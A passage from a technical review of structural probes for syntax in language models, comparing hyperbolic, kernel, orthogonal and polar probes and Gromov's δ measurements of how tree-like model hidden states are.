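It also doesn't show which property of the hyperbolic readout helps. As the curvature shrinks toward zero, the readout loses both the exponential growth of hyperbolic space and its dependence on the lengths of the individual vectors. Hewitt and Manning's depth probe shows that a vector's length, after a suitable projection, tracks the word's depth in the parse tree, which could help predict distances. A flat readout that used both the difference between two vectors and their lengths would be a useful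 comparison, but Chen and colleagues did not include one.

### Whether the probe is a better parser

Chen and colleagues address the worry that a probe may learn to parse by itself. They argue that theirs is "not a better parser", because it scores no higher than the Euclidean probe on embeddings without syntactic information. They tested two kinds of such embeddings, ELMo0, which consists of ELMo's context-free word vectors, and embeddings that contain only word positions.

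ELMo0 is a weak test of this because its embeddings are context-free. "Dog" and "barked" get the same vectors in every sentence, so either probe must always predict the same distance between them. The two words are one edge apart in "The dog barked" but three edges apart in "The man whose dog slept barked", and no distance formula can get both right. A low score on ELMo0 is therefore weak evidence of how well a readout would do with information that varies between sentences.

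Hewitt and Manning's untrained-network baseline would be a more demanding test, since its output contains context but no learned syntax. A large Poincaré gain there would show that the readout benefits from context even when the network has learned no grammar. Chen and colleagues did not include this baseline in their comparison.

Their appendix has a more informative experiment. They replaced the linear map with a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a small neural network that reads a sentence word by word and carries information forward. This lets the probe add context of its own. They trained each of these probes for distance and depth together, so the right comparison is with linear probes trained in the same way:

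| Embeddings | Linear, Euclidean | Linear, Poincaré | GRU, Euclidean | GRU, Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo0 (context-free) | 20.1 | 19.3 | 68.4 | 74.1 |
| Word positions only | 43.4 | 45.1 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| ELMo, first layer | 69.8 | 73.3 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 73.8 | 78.2 | 79.3 | 86.8 |

The figures are UUAS scores. With a GRU, both probes recover far more of the trees from ELMo0, and Chen and colleagues conclude that both can now learn syntax themselves. The Poincaré probe also beats the Euclidean one by 5.7 points. Both use the same word vectors, and the GRU learned to use context from the treebank, so hyperbolic distance was better for reading out syntax that did not come from a language model. If so, an advantage of similar size on BERT is weak evidence about how BERT itself arranges syntax.

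The other rows complicate this reading. On ELMo's first layer, the linear Poincaré probe leads by 3.5 points, but the lead disappears with a GRU. Apparently, a flexible enough network can learn to fit its output to either geometry. On BERT-base, the lead grows from 4.4 points to 7.5 with a GRU, but the Euclidean GRU probe's score is suspiciously low. It is 8.5 points below the same probe's score on ELMo, although BERT gave better results with linear probes. It is also slightly below the 79.8 of the linear probe that Hewitt and Manning trained for distance alone. The Euclidean GRU probe may have been poorly trained. The table has only one score for each condition, so it doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs.

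The joint training results also weaken the claim about embeddings without syntax. On word positions alone, the linear Poincaré probe scored 1.7 points higher than the Euclidean one, whereas the Euclidean probe scored higher in the main experiment. The difference is small, but so is the 1.0-point fall on ELMo0 that Chen and colleagues cite as support.

*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) measures how much Euclidean probes memorise their training data by training them to predict randomly generated trees over the words of real sentences. This test adapts Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to whole trees. Chen and colleagues report no such test for the Poincaré probe.

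They describe the work as exploratory and write that "we cannot conclude that the syntactic subspaces are indeed hyperbolic". They suggest that BERT's syntax may be "geometrically more similar" to a Poincaré ball than to a flat space. The GRU results are also consistent with a weaker conclusion, that squared hyperbolic distance is a good function for predicting tree distances from several kinds of vector.

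### Hyperbolic probes on later models

Few researchers have repeated the comparison. The closest to a replication is *Fully Hyperbolic Neural Networks* (2021), which introduces HyboNet, a network that performs all its operations in hyperbolic space. The paper applies Chen and colleagues' method to HyboNet, a partly hyperbolic Transformer and a Euclidean Transformer, using English sentences annotated by an automatic parser. The probe recovered the trees best from HyboNet and worst from the Euclidean Transformer.

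This experiment varies the model but always uses a hyperbolic probe. A hyperbolic probe may suit a hyperbolic model simply because their geometries match. Without Euclidean probes for comparison, the results can't show which kind of probe works better on an ordinary language model.

Work on larger models has mostly used Euclidean distance. Diego-Simón and colleagues used the structural probe and an extension, the Polar Probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each link. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits squared Euclidean distance at rank 64, and Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, use plain Euclidean distance to recover trees that Qwen models traverse in a reasoning task. None of these studies set out to compare geometries, so their use of Euclidean probes is not evidence that hyperbolic ones would do worse. The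 four-point gain on BERT is still a result about models from 2018 and 2019.

A hyperbolic probe has outperformed a matched Euclidean one on a recent model, but the probe was trained on uncertainty rather than syntax. In *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a hyperbolic probe to arrange a model's internal states by how uncertain its next-token predictions are. They then used the probe's geometry to adjust the states at uncertain tokens during mathematical reasoning, which raised accuracy by up to 1.8 points in five of six combinations of model and benchmark. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the gain disappeared with a Euclidean probe trained in the same way.

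That comparison has a matched control, which the headline results on BERT lack. However, the probe begins with a two-layer neural network instead of a linear projection, so a good result doesn't show that a linear subspace contains the information. Zhang and colleagues ran the Euclidean control on only one model, and they chose the size of the hyperbolic adjustments using the same benchmarks.

### Gromov's δ: a test with four points

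Probes test geometry indirectly, through their accuracy. Another approach is to calculate how tree-like the distances between a model's vectors are, usually with Gromov's δ. This requires no training on dependency trees.

Any four points can be split into two pairs in three ways. Adding the distances within the two pairs gives one sum for each split. δ is half the difference between the two largest sums. For distances along a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so δ is zero.

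Take "The", "adopted", "barked" and "she" from the example sentence "The dog she adopted barked", and use their tree distances:

- "The"–"barked" plus "adopted"–"she": 2 + 1 = 3
- "The"–"adopted" plus "barked"–"she": 2 + 3 = 5
- "The"–"she" plus "adopted"–"barked": 3 + 2 = 5

The two largest sums are equal, as they must be for a tree.

In a flat square with sides of length 1, each pair of opposite sides has a total length of 2, and the diagonals total 2.83. δ is half the difference, or about 0.41. For a square with sides of length 10, δ is 4.1. No single δ therefore works for every set of four points in flat space, which is why *From Trees to Continuous Embeddings and Back* (2020) uses Euclidean space as its example of a space that is not δ-hyperbolic. In hyperbolic space, δ stays below a fixed limit however far apart the points are.

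For a set of vectors, researchers take the largest δ over all groups of four, or estimate it from a sample. They often divide it by the diameter, the largest distance in the set, to compare models whose vectors have different lengths. For the square, this ratio is 0.29 at any size.

A low δ need not indicate a meaningful hierarchy, because unstructured vectors can also look tree-like by this measure. If four points are all equally far from one another, the three sums are equal and δ is zero. These distances fit a star-shaped tree whose centre is not one of the four points. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly equidistant. For four random Gaussian vectors in 768 dimensions, δ is typically about 1% of the distance between them.

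### Measurements on large language models

In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first systematic study of δ inside current language models. They tested ten open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from four benchmarks that cover mathematics, programming, pronoun resolution and truthfulness. For each prompt and layer, they sampled 2,000 groups of four tokens, estimated δ from the Euclidean distances between the full vectors, and divided it by the diameter.

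The clearest pattern was across layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median ratio was about 0.995 in the middle layers on all four benchmarks and fell to between 0.55 and 0.68 in the final layer. The ratio fell between the middle and final layers in every model on every benchmark. By this measure, the middle layers are the least tree-like, and the final layers are considerably more tree-like.

Model size made little difference, with the final-layer median over all benchmarks changing by only 0.03 between the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the base model. Training had a larger effect. On programming prompts, the median was 0.68 for the base Qwen model and 0.44 for a version specialised in code. Yang and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold many kinds of information that don't fit one tree, and that the final layers compress this information to predict the next token. They acknowledge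 that their measurements don't identify a cause.

The reported values are also too high for the ratio that Yang and colleagues define. *On the Hyperbolicity of Small-World and Tree-Like Random Graphs* (2012) notes that δ can never exceed half the diameter, a consequence of the triangle inequality. The ratio therefore can't exceed 0.5, yet their middle-layer values are almost 1. For Euclidean distances, Ptolemy's inequality, which relates the six distances between four points, lowers the maximum to about 0.29, the value for a square. Even the lowest final-layer median they list for the larger models, 0.405, is above this. Some researchers double δ before dividing, but this would raise the Euclidean limit only to 0.59.

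The published values therefore can't come from the formula as printed. The change between middle and final layers may still reflect something real, since the researchers presumably used the same calculation throughout. But without knowing what that calculation was, we can't be sure that a lower value means more tree-like distances. The layer pattern is tentative until someone reproduces it with a statistic whose values stay within its possible range.

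Other measurements don't settle the matter. Patil and colleagues cite δ values between 0.08 and 0.12 for the token embeddings of several language models as evidence of hyperbolic structure. Yang and colleagues report median values from 0.31 to 0.91 for the embedding layer of Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the benchmark. The choice of model alone can't explain so large a gap. *HELM* (2025), which introduces a language model built in hyperbolic space, instead uses Ricci curvature, a measure of how space bends around each point. It reports negative curvature that varies substantially between token embeddings, so its model combines spaces of different curvature, whereas a single Poincaré ball has the same curvature everywhere.

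### Why a syntactic subspace can differ from the whole space

All these measurements use complete vectors, which contain word meanings, positions, topic and much else besides syntax. A probe first applies a learned projection that discards or shrinks most of this other information, so the projected distances can be perfectly tree-like even when the original distances are not.

Suppose four coordinates of an embedding place the words of the example sentence in an exact Pythagorean tree. Two more coordinates, unrelated to syntax, put "The", "adopted", "barked" and "she" at successive corners of a square with sides of 10.

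With all six coordinates, the three sums of distances are 28.4, 20.2 and 20.2, so δ is 4.1. The diameter is 14.2, and the ratio of δ to the diameter is 0.29, about as far from a tree as Euclidean distances can get. The large variation in the two unrelated coordinates determines δ, but a structural probe can set those coordinates to zero and recover every tree distance exactly.

Conversely, unstructured random vectors have a low δ, although no projection of them will reveal grammar in new sentences. A high or low δ for the whole space therefore doesn't show how a model encodes syntax.

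In BERT and ELMo, probes recover syntax best from middle layers, while Yang and colleagues found the middle layers of newer models the least tree-like. Both patterns could hold even in the same model, because its middle layers could contain an accurate tree in a few dimensions and a great deal of other information in the rest.

Measuring δ after the projection would not solve the problem. Training makes a probe's predicted distances resemble tree distances, so δ will be low whenever the probe works well, whether its readout is flat or hyperbolic. The projected vectors are points in a flat space and acquire a curvature only when a researcher chooses a distance formula for them. Testing whether BERT's syntactic subspace is hyperbolic therefore means testing whether a hyperbolic formula predicts trees better than equally flexible alternatives, such as the RBF probe, which takes its distances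 from a Gaussian kernel.

### Euclidean twins for hyperbolic models

Recent research on images and text has produced the kind of control that would help here. Vision-language models place pictures and captions in a shared space so that matching pairs lie close together. Hyperbolic versions are designed to put general concepts, such as "animal", near the centre and specific ones, such as "corgi", further out. Like the Poincaré probe, they pass vectors from a Euclidean network through an exponential map.

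In *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026) examined four of these designs, each in two sizes. Training flattened the space in all of them, reaching the minimum allowed curvature within the first tenth of the training steps. The exponential map barely changed distances or angles, and removing it from the trained models changed average classification scores by less than 0.1 points and average retrieval scores by less than 0.25.

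Byrman and colleagues then trained a Euclidean version of each model from scratch, with the same data, losses and schedule. The Euclidean versions had higher average classification scores in six of eight cases and higher retrieval scores in seven. The differences were small and each model was trained only once, so they conclude that the two geometries perform about equally well.

Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, reached a similar conclusion from seven published models. They measured the factor by which the exponential map stretches distances perpendicular to the radius. It never exceeded 1.022, so the models were using a nearly flat part of hyperbolic space. They stress that this doesn't prove that the models lack a hierarchy or that other hyperbolic designs would behave the same way.

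The Poincaré probe probably uses curvature. Chen and colleagues fixed the curvature at −1 in their main experiments, so training could not flatten the space. The probe also has to match the absolute size of tree distances. Two words nine edges apart should be at hyperbolic distance 3, so at least one of them must lie 1.5 or more from the centre. There the exponential map stretches distances perpendicular to the radius by at least 42%. Removing the map from a trained probe would therefore probably change its predictions.

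The matched comparison from the vision-language work could also be applied to BERT. It would compare the hyperbolic probe with a Euclidean probe that has the same rank, the same redundant second matrix and the same training procedure, with both probes trained several times. Chen and colleagues' experiment with different curvatures comes closest, because its flat limit is a Euclidean probe, but it covers only one layer of BERT-base. Running both probes on the output of an untrained network would also show how much of the hyperbolic advantage depends on what the language model has learned.

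## Kernel probes and other readouts of a linear projection

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced squared Euclidean distance with distances based on kernels, functions that measure how similar two vectors are. With the Gaussian or radial-basis-function (RBF) kernel, their probe recovered more dependency edges than the structural probe in all six languages they tested. They took this to imply that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly. The scores don't support that conclusion, because the two probes recover the same tree for any given projection matrix. The gain must therefore come from which matrix the training finds.

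### From inner products to kernels

White and colleagues start from the observation that the structural probe is a case of metric learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns a distance function from examples. Write x = Bh_i and y = Bh_j for the projected embeddings of two words. Their squared Euclidean distance needs only inner products:

||x − y||² = x·x − 2x·y + y·y

A kernel κ(x, y) equals the inner product of x and y after some transformation of both vectors, often into a much larger space. Putting a kernel in place of each inner product gives a new squared distance:

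D² = κ(x, x) − 2κ(x, y) + κ(y, y)

This is the squared distance between the transformed vectors, but nobody has to compute the transformation, which for the RBF kernel leads into a space with infinitely many dimensions. White and colleagues tried three kernels:

| Kernel | κ(x, y) |
|---|---|
| Polynomial | (x·y + c)^d |
| Sigmoid | tanh(a x·y + b) |
| RBF | exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) |

Apart from settings such as c and σ, the only parameters are still the entries of B, so a kernel probe is the same size as a structural probe of the same rank. White and colleagues wanted the sizes to match because a neural network would have had many more parameters than the linear probe, making the comparison unfair.

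All three kernels act on embeddings that B has already projected. Like the Poincaré probe, a kernel probe can use only what a linear projection preserves. Even a large gain could therefore show at most that squared Euclidean distance is the wrong function to apply within a linear subspace, not that syntax lies outside one.

### Results in six languages

White and colleagues used the final layer of multilingual BERT and up to 12,000 sentences per language from Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks that share one annotation scheme. They obtained these UUAS scores:

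| Language | Linear | Polynomial | Sigmoid | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 50.10 | 43.14 | 60.99 |
| English | 57.96 | 59.67 | 41.62 | 62.77 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 57.12 | 53.14 | 63.08 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 67.58 | 44.48 | 71.87 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 54.43 | 44.30 | 56.96 |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 55.29 | 51.77 | 61.67 |

The linear column gives results for their own version of Hewitt and Manning's probe. Its English score is more than 20 points below the original result on BERT-base, but the model, layer and treebank all differ, so only comparisons within the table are informative.

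The RBF probe gained between 2.6 points in Basque and 8.4 in Tamil, and the gain was statistically significant in every language under a permutation test. The polynomial probe did better than the linear one in English and Tamil but worse in the other four languages. The sigmoid probe had the lowest scores in all six languages.

DSpr, which scores the order of all the distances in a sentence, gives a less favourable picture of the RBF kernel:

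| Language | Linear | RBF |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF probe is ahead in three languages and behind in three.

White and colleagues also added two penalties to the loss, one that keeps the entries of BᵀB small and one that favours a low rank. They credit the gain to the RBF kernel combined with these penalties, but they don't say which probes in the comparison used them. If the linear baseline had no penalty, some of the gain may come from the penalties rather than the kernel.

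The polynomial scores also show how strongly the results depend on training. For degree 2, the formula works out as

D² = 2c||x − y||² + (||x||⁴ − 2(x·y)² + ||y||⁴)

If c is large and the entries of B are correspondingly small, the part in brackets becomes negligible and the rest is squared Euclidean distance. With suitable settings, a polynomial probe can therefore approximate the linear probe arbitrarily closely, yet it scored 8.3 points lower than the linear probe in Basque. A probe's score therefore seems to be a poor guide to what its readout could achieve with a different matrix or different settings.

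### The same matrix gives the same tree

For the RBF kernel, κ(x, x) is always 1, because a vector is at distance zero from itself. Writing r for the Euclidean distance ||x − y|| between the projected embeddings, the squared RBF distance is

D² = 2 − 2 exp(−r²/2σ²)

White and colleagues give this formula but don't mention its main consequence, which is that for a given B, UUAS and DSpr are the same whether the readout is squared Euclidean distance or RBF distance. As r grows, the exponential shrinks and D² always rises, so word pairs have the same order under both distances. The minimum spanning tree used for UUAS and the rank correlation used for DSpr depend only on that order.

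The invented distances for "The dog she adopted barked" from the first section show this. Setting 2σ² to 1/ln 2 simplifies the formula to D² = 2 − 2^(1 − r²):

| Pair | Tree distance | Squared Euclidean | Squared RBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| she – adopted | 1 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| The – dog | 1 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| dog – adopted | 1 | 1.1 | 1.07 |
| adopted – barked | 2 | 1.4 | 1.24 |
| dog – barked | 1 | 1.6 | 1.34 |
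| dog – she | 2 | 1.9 | 1.46 |
| The – adopted | 2 | 2.2 | 1.56 |
| she – barked | 3 | 2.3 | 1.59 |
| The – barked | 2 | 2.4 | 1.62 |
| The – she | 3 | 2.6 | 1.67 |

The last two columns rise together, so both give the same spanning tree, with the same wrong edge, and the same scores.

The only exception comes from rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, D² rounds to exactly 2 once r² exceeds about 35σ², so pairs of very distant words can tie. Such ties can only lose information about the order of the distances.

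A structural probe could therefore have achieved every RBF score in White and colleagues' results. With the matrix that RBF training found for Tamil, Hewitt and Manning's distance formula would give a UUAS of 56.96, the same as the kernel, barring ties. In Basque, Tamil and Turkish, the RBF matrix beats the linear probe's own matrix on both UUAS and DSpr, so the linear probe's training missed a better matrix. The experiment slightly strengthens the case for a linear subspace, since it shows that a linear projection and a Euclidean distance can recover more syntax from multilingual BERT than the linear baseline suggested.

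The polynomial and sigmoid kernels are different because their distances depend on where the two vectors lie as well as on the difference between them. For example, with c = 0 and d = 2, the polynomial distance between a vector and its exact opposite is zero. These kernels can change how pairs rank by distance and so recover a different tree from the same projection, as the Poincaré probe can. They are also the two kernels that brought no consistent gain.

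In 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues still listed the kernel probe among those that "relax the linear constraint". That description fits the polynomial and sigmoid versions but not the RBF version, which recovers nothing that the structural probe couldn't.

### An edge detector

The kernel does change the loss, and therefore the matrix that training finds. D² stays below 2 however far apart two words are. White and colleagues point out this limit and suggest it may help explain why the RBF probe does better on UUAS than on DSpr. The limit affects training more drastically than they suggest.

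Linked words have a tree distance of 1, which the probe matches exactly when r² = 2σ² ln 2, or about 1.39σ². All other pairs have a tree distance d of at least 2, which D² can't reach. Their error |d − D²| is therefore always d − D², and the loss for a sentence is, up to a constant factor,

Σ_linked |1 − D²| + Σ_unlinked (d − D²)

In the second sum, the true distance d is constant with respect to B, so it doesn't affect the gradient. Training pushes two unlinked words apart in the same way whether they are 2 edges apart in the tree or 20. The RBF probe can therefore learn from the treebank only which pairs of words have an edge between them.

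The push also weakens quickly with distance. With the table's value of σ, the slope of D² with respect to r² halves whenever r² grows by 1, so an unlinked pair at r² = 1 has eight times the effect of one at r² = 4. Training therefore concentrates on unlinked words that lie close together, which are the pairs most likely to become false edges in the spanning tree.

Hewitt and Manning's loss puts more emphasis on unlinked pairs of words, which don't count towards UUAS. These pairs make up 90% of the terms for a 20-word sentence, which has 190 pairs and only 19 edges. In the five-word example, they account for 2.4 of the total absolute error of 3.4.

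The two losses can lead to different matrices even for a small tree, such as the star formed by "dog" and its three neighbours. The structural probe's loss is zero when the three edges are at right angles, which puts the outer words at a squared distance of 2 from one another. The RBF loss is lower if the edges spread out to 120° in a plane, which keeps linked words at a squared distance of 1 but moves the outer words to 3. The order of the distances is the same in both arrangements, but the second has a wider gap between linked and unlinked pairs, so it can tolerate larger errors before the spanning tree includes a wrong edge. This is a plausible source of the gain in UUAS, though White and colleagues ran no experiment that isolates it. One such experiment would train an ordinary structural probe with tree distances capped at 2, ignoring predictions that overshoot the cap.

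The gain is still meaningful given the derivation, because it suggests that a linear projection of multilingual BERT's last layer can recover the tree's edges better than it can fit the full table of distances. This is a fact about the embeddings, but only about which part of the tree is easiest to recover linearly.

There is also some doubt about whether the baseline used squared Euclidean distance, as Hewitt and Manning's probe did. White and colleagues print its formula with plain distance, which would have been an extra handicap, but they probably squared it in practice. Hall Maudslay and colleagues, whose experimental design they follow, also print the plain distance but explain in a footnote that they squared it for training. White and colleagues also refer elsewhere to Hewitt and Manning's distance as squared. Their paper doesn't link to any code that would settle the question. The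 equivalence of the trees holds in either case, since taking a square root doesn't change the order of the distances.

### A larger gain without a kernel

A gain of this size is possible without a kernel. The RBF kernel added 4.8 points in English, while Hall Maudslay and colleagues' "parser", which changed only the loss, added 11.1. Both experiments used the final layer of multilingual BERT and Universal Dependencies treebanks of at most 12,000 sentences. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested nine languages, including all six that White and colleagues used.

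In the example sentence, the true edges have predicted lengths of 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.6, totaling 4.4. The spanning tree replaces the last edge with the false one of length 1.4, which brings the total to 4.2. The parser's loss is the difference, 0.2. The three shared edges cancel, so only two of the ten distances contribute to the loss. Training shortens "dog"–"barked" and lengthens "adopted"–"barked" until the true edge is shorter and the loss is zero.

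Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that such a probe can reach zero loss by marking each pair of words as "near" or "far". The RBF loss has almost the same target, but the RBF probe does better on DSpr. It did worse than the structural probe in only three of six languages, while the parser did worse in all nine. One likely reason is that the RBF loss holds every edge to the same length and pushes every unlinked pair apart, while the parser's loss stops adjusting distances once the correct tree is the shortest.

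One reviewer of the parser study objected that if a probe is trained on trees, one cannot tell whether it discovered them in the embeddings "organically". Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe is also trained on the trees, in the form of distance tables. The reply is sound because a tree and its distance table contain the same information. It also applies to the RBF probe, which is trained only on the edges.

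They tentatively recommend UUAS over DSpr, partly because parsing researchers have long used it and understand it well. They also ask researchers to separate conclusions about a language model from conclusions about the tool used to measure it. White and colleagues' result is mainly about the tool.

The loss has a similar effect in newer models. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of linear projection on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. These included the structural probe and a head-word probe, which turned projected distances into probabilities and used them to pick each word's head. The head-word probe was trained with the standard classification loss. It generally scored higher than the structural probe, even though it also had to get the direction of each edge right. The comparison is imperfect because only the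 head-word probe included punctuation.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested whether a model's probe scores predict how often it assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical counterpart. Across their whole benchmark, neither probe's scores did. A loss that produces better trees therefore does not necessarily produce a better measure of a model's grammatical ability.

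### The resemblance to self-attention

White and colleagues explain their result by comparing the RBF kernel with self-attention, the mechanism by which BERT decides how much each word's vector should draw on every other word's. BERT computes the strength of attention between words i and j from two learned matrices, K and Q. Before normalisation, it is

exp((Kh_i)·(Qh_j)/√m)

where m is the number of dimensions after projection. If the projected vectors x and y both have length 1, then ||x − y||² equals 2 − 2x·y. With σ² = √m, the RBF kernel becomes a constant times exp(x·y/√m), which has the same form as attention. White and colleagues infer that BERT's syntactic information lives in an "RBF-like space", where its attention layers can use it to focus on syntactically close words.

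The argument depends on several assumptions. The probe's training doesn't ensure that the projected vectors have a length of 1. A distance is the same in both directions, but attention uses two different matrices, so "dog" can attend strongly to "barked" while "barked" attends only weakly to "dog". White and colleagues also point out that they probed BERT's last layer, whose output doesn't go into any attention layer. They answer that BERT adds each layer's output to its input, so the final vectors should still resemble the earlier ones.

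Even with these assumptions, the resemblance is no reason to prefer the RBF readout. For vectors of length 1, squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2x·y, which puts the pairs in the same order as both the RBF kernel and the attention formula. Only this order affects the recovered tree, and in this respect the structural probe resembles self-attention just as closely. Syntax may well be stored in a form that attention can use, but showing this would require evidence from the attention layers.

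### An attempted replication

In *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, Pal and Pawar (2024) tried to reproduce White and colleagues' probes but could not. They say the original paper doesn't explain how to compute the distance between two embeddings, although it does give the formula. They then designed simpler versions that apply a non-linear function φ to each projected embedding separately and take the Euclidean distance between the results.

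These probes were trained on the English Web Treebank, which includes blogs, emails and reviews. On the last layer of BERT, the RBF probe reached a UUAS of 69.71, compared with 66.65 for the linear probe. On BERT-large, the RBF probe scored 60.77 and the linear probe 60.10. Accuracy stopped rising at a rank of about 64 or 128, as it had in Hewitt and Manning's experiments.

The formula that Pal and Pawar print for the RBF version cannot have produced these results. It is

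φ(x) = exp(−||x||²/2σ²)

which reduces each word to one number between 0 and 1. All the words of a sentence then lie on a line, and the minimum spanning tree simply links each word to the next one along it. In such a chain no word has more than two neighbours, so at least one of the three edges at "dog" would always be missing. Suppose that 10 words of a 20-word sentence have only one neighbour each in the true tree. A chain could then recover at most 15 of the 19 edges, even if the numbers were in the best possible order.

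A probe trained with this formula would also learn nothing about syntax. Two numbers between 0 and 1 always differ by less than 1, while every tree distance is at least 1. Training would therefore push all pairs of words apart, linked or not, and the treebank's distances would only add a constant to the loss. A probe trained this way could hardly reach 69.71.

Pal and Pawar probably ran something different from the printed formula. Their polynomial and sigmoid functions act on each coordinate separately, and an RBF version of that kind would avoid both problems. It could also reorder pairs of words, so a reliable gain would be evidence for a non-linear readout, unlike White and colleagues' result. But the gain on BERT-large is only 0.67 points, and Pal and Pawar report a single score for each condition, with no measure of variation between training runs. Their experiment is at best weak evidence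 for a non-linear readout, and it doesn't show whether the original kernel result is reliable.

### Rotation and scaling

Researchers have also learned more about syntax in language models by keeping squared Euclidean distance and giving the linear map more structure. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* splits the map into a rotation, followed by a separate scaling of each coordinate. This costs nothing in expressive power. Any matrix B is a product UDVᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal (rotations or reflections) and D only scales the coordinates. Since U comes last and leaves all distances unchanged, the probe can do without it. The predicted distance becomes

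Σ_k s_k² (v_k·(h_i − h_j))²

where the directions v_k are perpendicular to one another and s_k is the weight of each. A direction with a weight of zero contributes nothing, so counting the non-zero weights gives the number of dimensions that the probe uses.

On BERT-large, this orthogonal probe scored about the same as the structural probe, with a UUAS of 82.47 against 82.29 and a DSpr of 0.842 against 0.843. It was slightly worse at memorising random trees, which is an advantage in a probe. Scaling BERT's coordinates without first rotating them gave a DSpr of only 0.513, so the relevant directions don't match those coordinates.

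The weights allow a more direct test of the linear subspace claim than retraining at fixed ranks. Most of the 1,024 weights shrank to zero without any added pressure, and a penalty on the remaining ones reduced the number further. The correlations below are for the best layer in each case:

| Distance probe: dimensions | Correlation | Depth probe: dimensions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | 0.842 | 137 | 0.858 |
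| 76 | 0.835 | 26 | 0.856 |
| 21 | 0.784 | 2 | 0.832 |
| 14 | 0.746 | 1 | 0.822 |

A depth probe reaches most of its full accuracy with a single dimension, while a distance probe needs several dozen dimensions for full accuracy. With only one direction v, the predicted depth is (s v·h)², the square of one weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. If that sum has the same sign for all the words in a sentence, it ranks them by depth just as well without the square. Depth would then be close to "linearly encoded" in the stricter sense of a linear readout, which tree distance can never be. The paper doesn't report the signs, so this is a conjecture.

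The same rotation can serve several tasks at once, each with its own weights. The researchers trained one rotation for dependency trees, WordNet's hierarchy of word meanings and word positions together. In layer 16 of BERT-large, the probe used 126 dimensions for distance in the dependency tree and 131 entirely different ones for distance in WordNet. Dependency distance shared 23 dimensions with the distance between positions in the sentence, as expected, because dependent words are often neighbours. In the last layer, the separation between grammar and meaning almost disappeared.

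Zero overlap in a middle layer is stronger evidence for a syntactic subspace than a plateau in accuracy, because it shows that the probe isn't just using a general-purpose sample of BERT's information. The result covers only two hierarchies, though, and other kinds of word meaning might overlap with syntax. Agarwal and colleagues also trained orthogonal probes on their 32 models and found that the scores closely tracked those of the structural probe.

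### Angles for the type of dependency

Squared distance can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because it ignores the type and direction of a dependency. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* that the angle of the difference between two linked words' embeddings contains this information. Their polar probe learns one linear map for both distance and angle. The first part of its loss is Hewitt and Manning's. The second part compares the projected differences of linked pairs, and is lowest when differences for the same dependency type point in the same direction and those for different types are perpendicular.

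To label an edge, the probe compares the edge's projected difference with an average vector for each type, such as subject or object, and picks the type whose vector is most nearly parallel or antiparallel to it. Swapping the two words reverses the difference, so the sign of the match shows which word is the head.

Diego-Simón and colleagues first measured whether edges of the same type have more similar angles than edges of different types, using the area under the ROC curve, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The polar probe scored 95%, compared with 80% for the raw activations and 74% for the structural probe's projection. On a model with random weights, the polar probe scored 50%. A projection trained for distance thus makes the type of a dependency harder to read from angles than it is in the raw activations, so the structural probe's subspace may not contain everything the model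 encodes about syntax.

On layer 16, the polar probe found the correct head and dependency type for 70.2% of words with BERT-large, 62.9% with Llama-2-7B and 60.6% with Mistral-7B. Its UUAS was about the same as the structural probe's. On Llama-2-7B, it did best at around 128 dimensions. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that the polar probe matches an earlier, more complicated labelled probe. That earlier probe's software, *Dependency Probing*, uses a second matrix to read each edge's type from the dependent word alone, and points all edges away from the most likely root.

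Unlike tree distance, dependency direction can have a linear readout. For a given dependency type, the polar probe finds the head from the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers in h_i − h_j, without squaring. Choosing the type also requires an absolute value, because either word could be the head. For linked words, dependency direction and type are therefore nearly "linearly encoded" in the second sense. The results hold for BERT and for two models with 7 billion parameters.

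The probe also comes closer than the others to finding additive directions, since it looks for one shared direction per type, like the shared difference in the "king" and "queen" example. But if each type had exactly one fixed vector, this would again distort some tree distances. In "The cat chased the mouse", suppose that the subject, object and determiner relations each had a perpendicular vector of length 1. The determiner vector would cancel between "The" and "the", so their squared distance would be 2, although they are 4 edges apart in the tree.

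This error would not affect UUAS, because every true edge still has length 1 and every other pair is at least 2 apart. It would affect DSpr, which Diego-Simón and colleagues don't report. They also read the directions without adding any of them to an embedding, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding the subject vector to a word's embedding would make a model treat that word as a subject.

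## Mutual information and description length

The comparisons so far have ranked probes by how accurately they recover trees. Another approach is to measure, in bits, how much information the embeddings hold about syntax. On the most obvious definition of information, however, this amount cannot depend on whether the encoding is linear.

### Why the amount of information ignores its form

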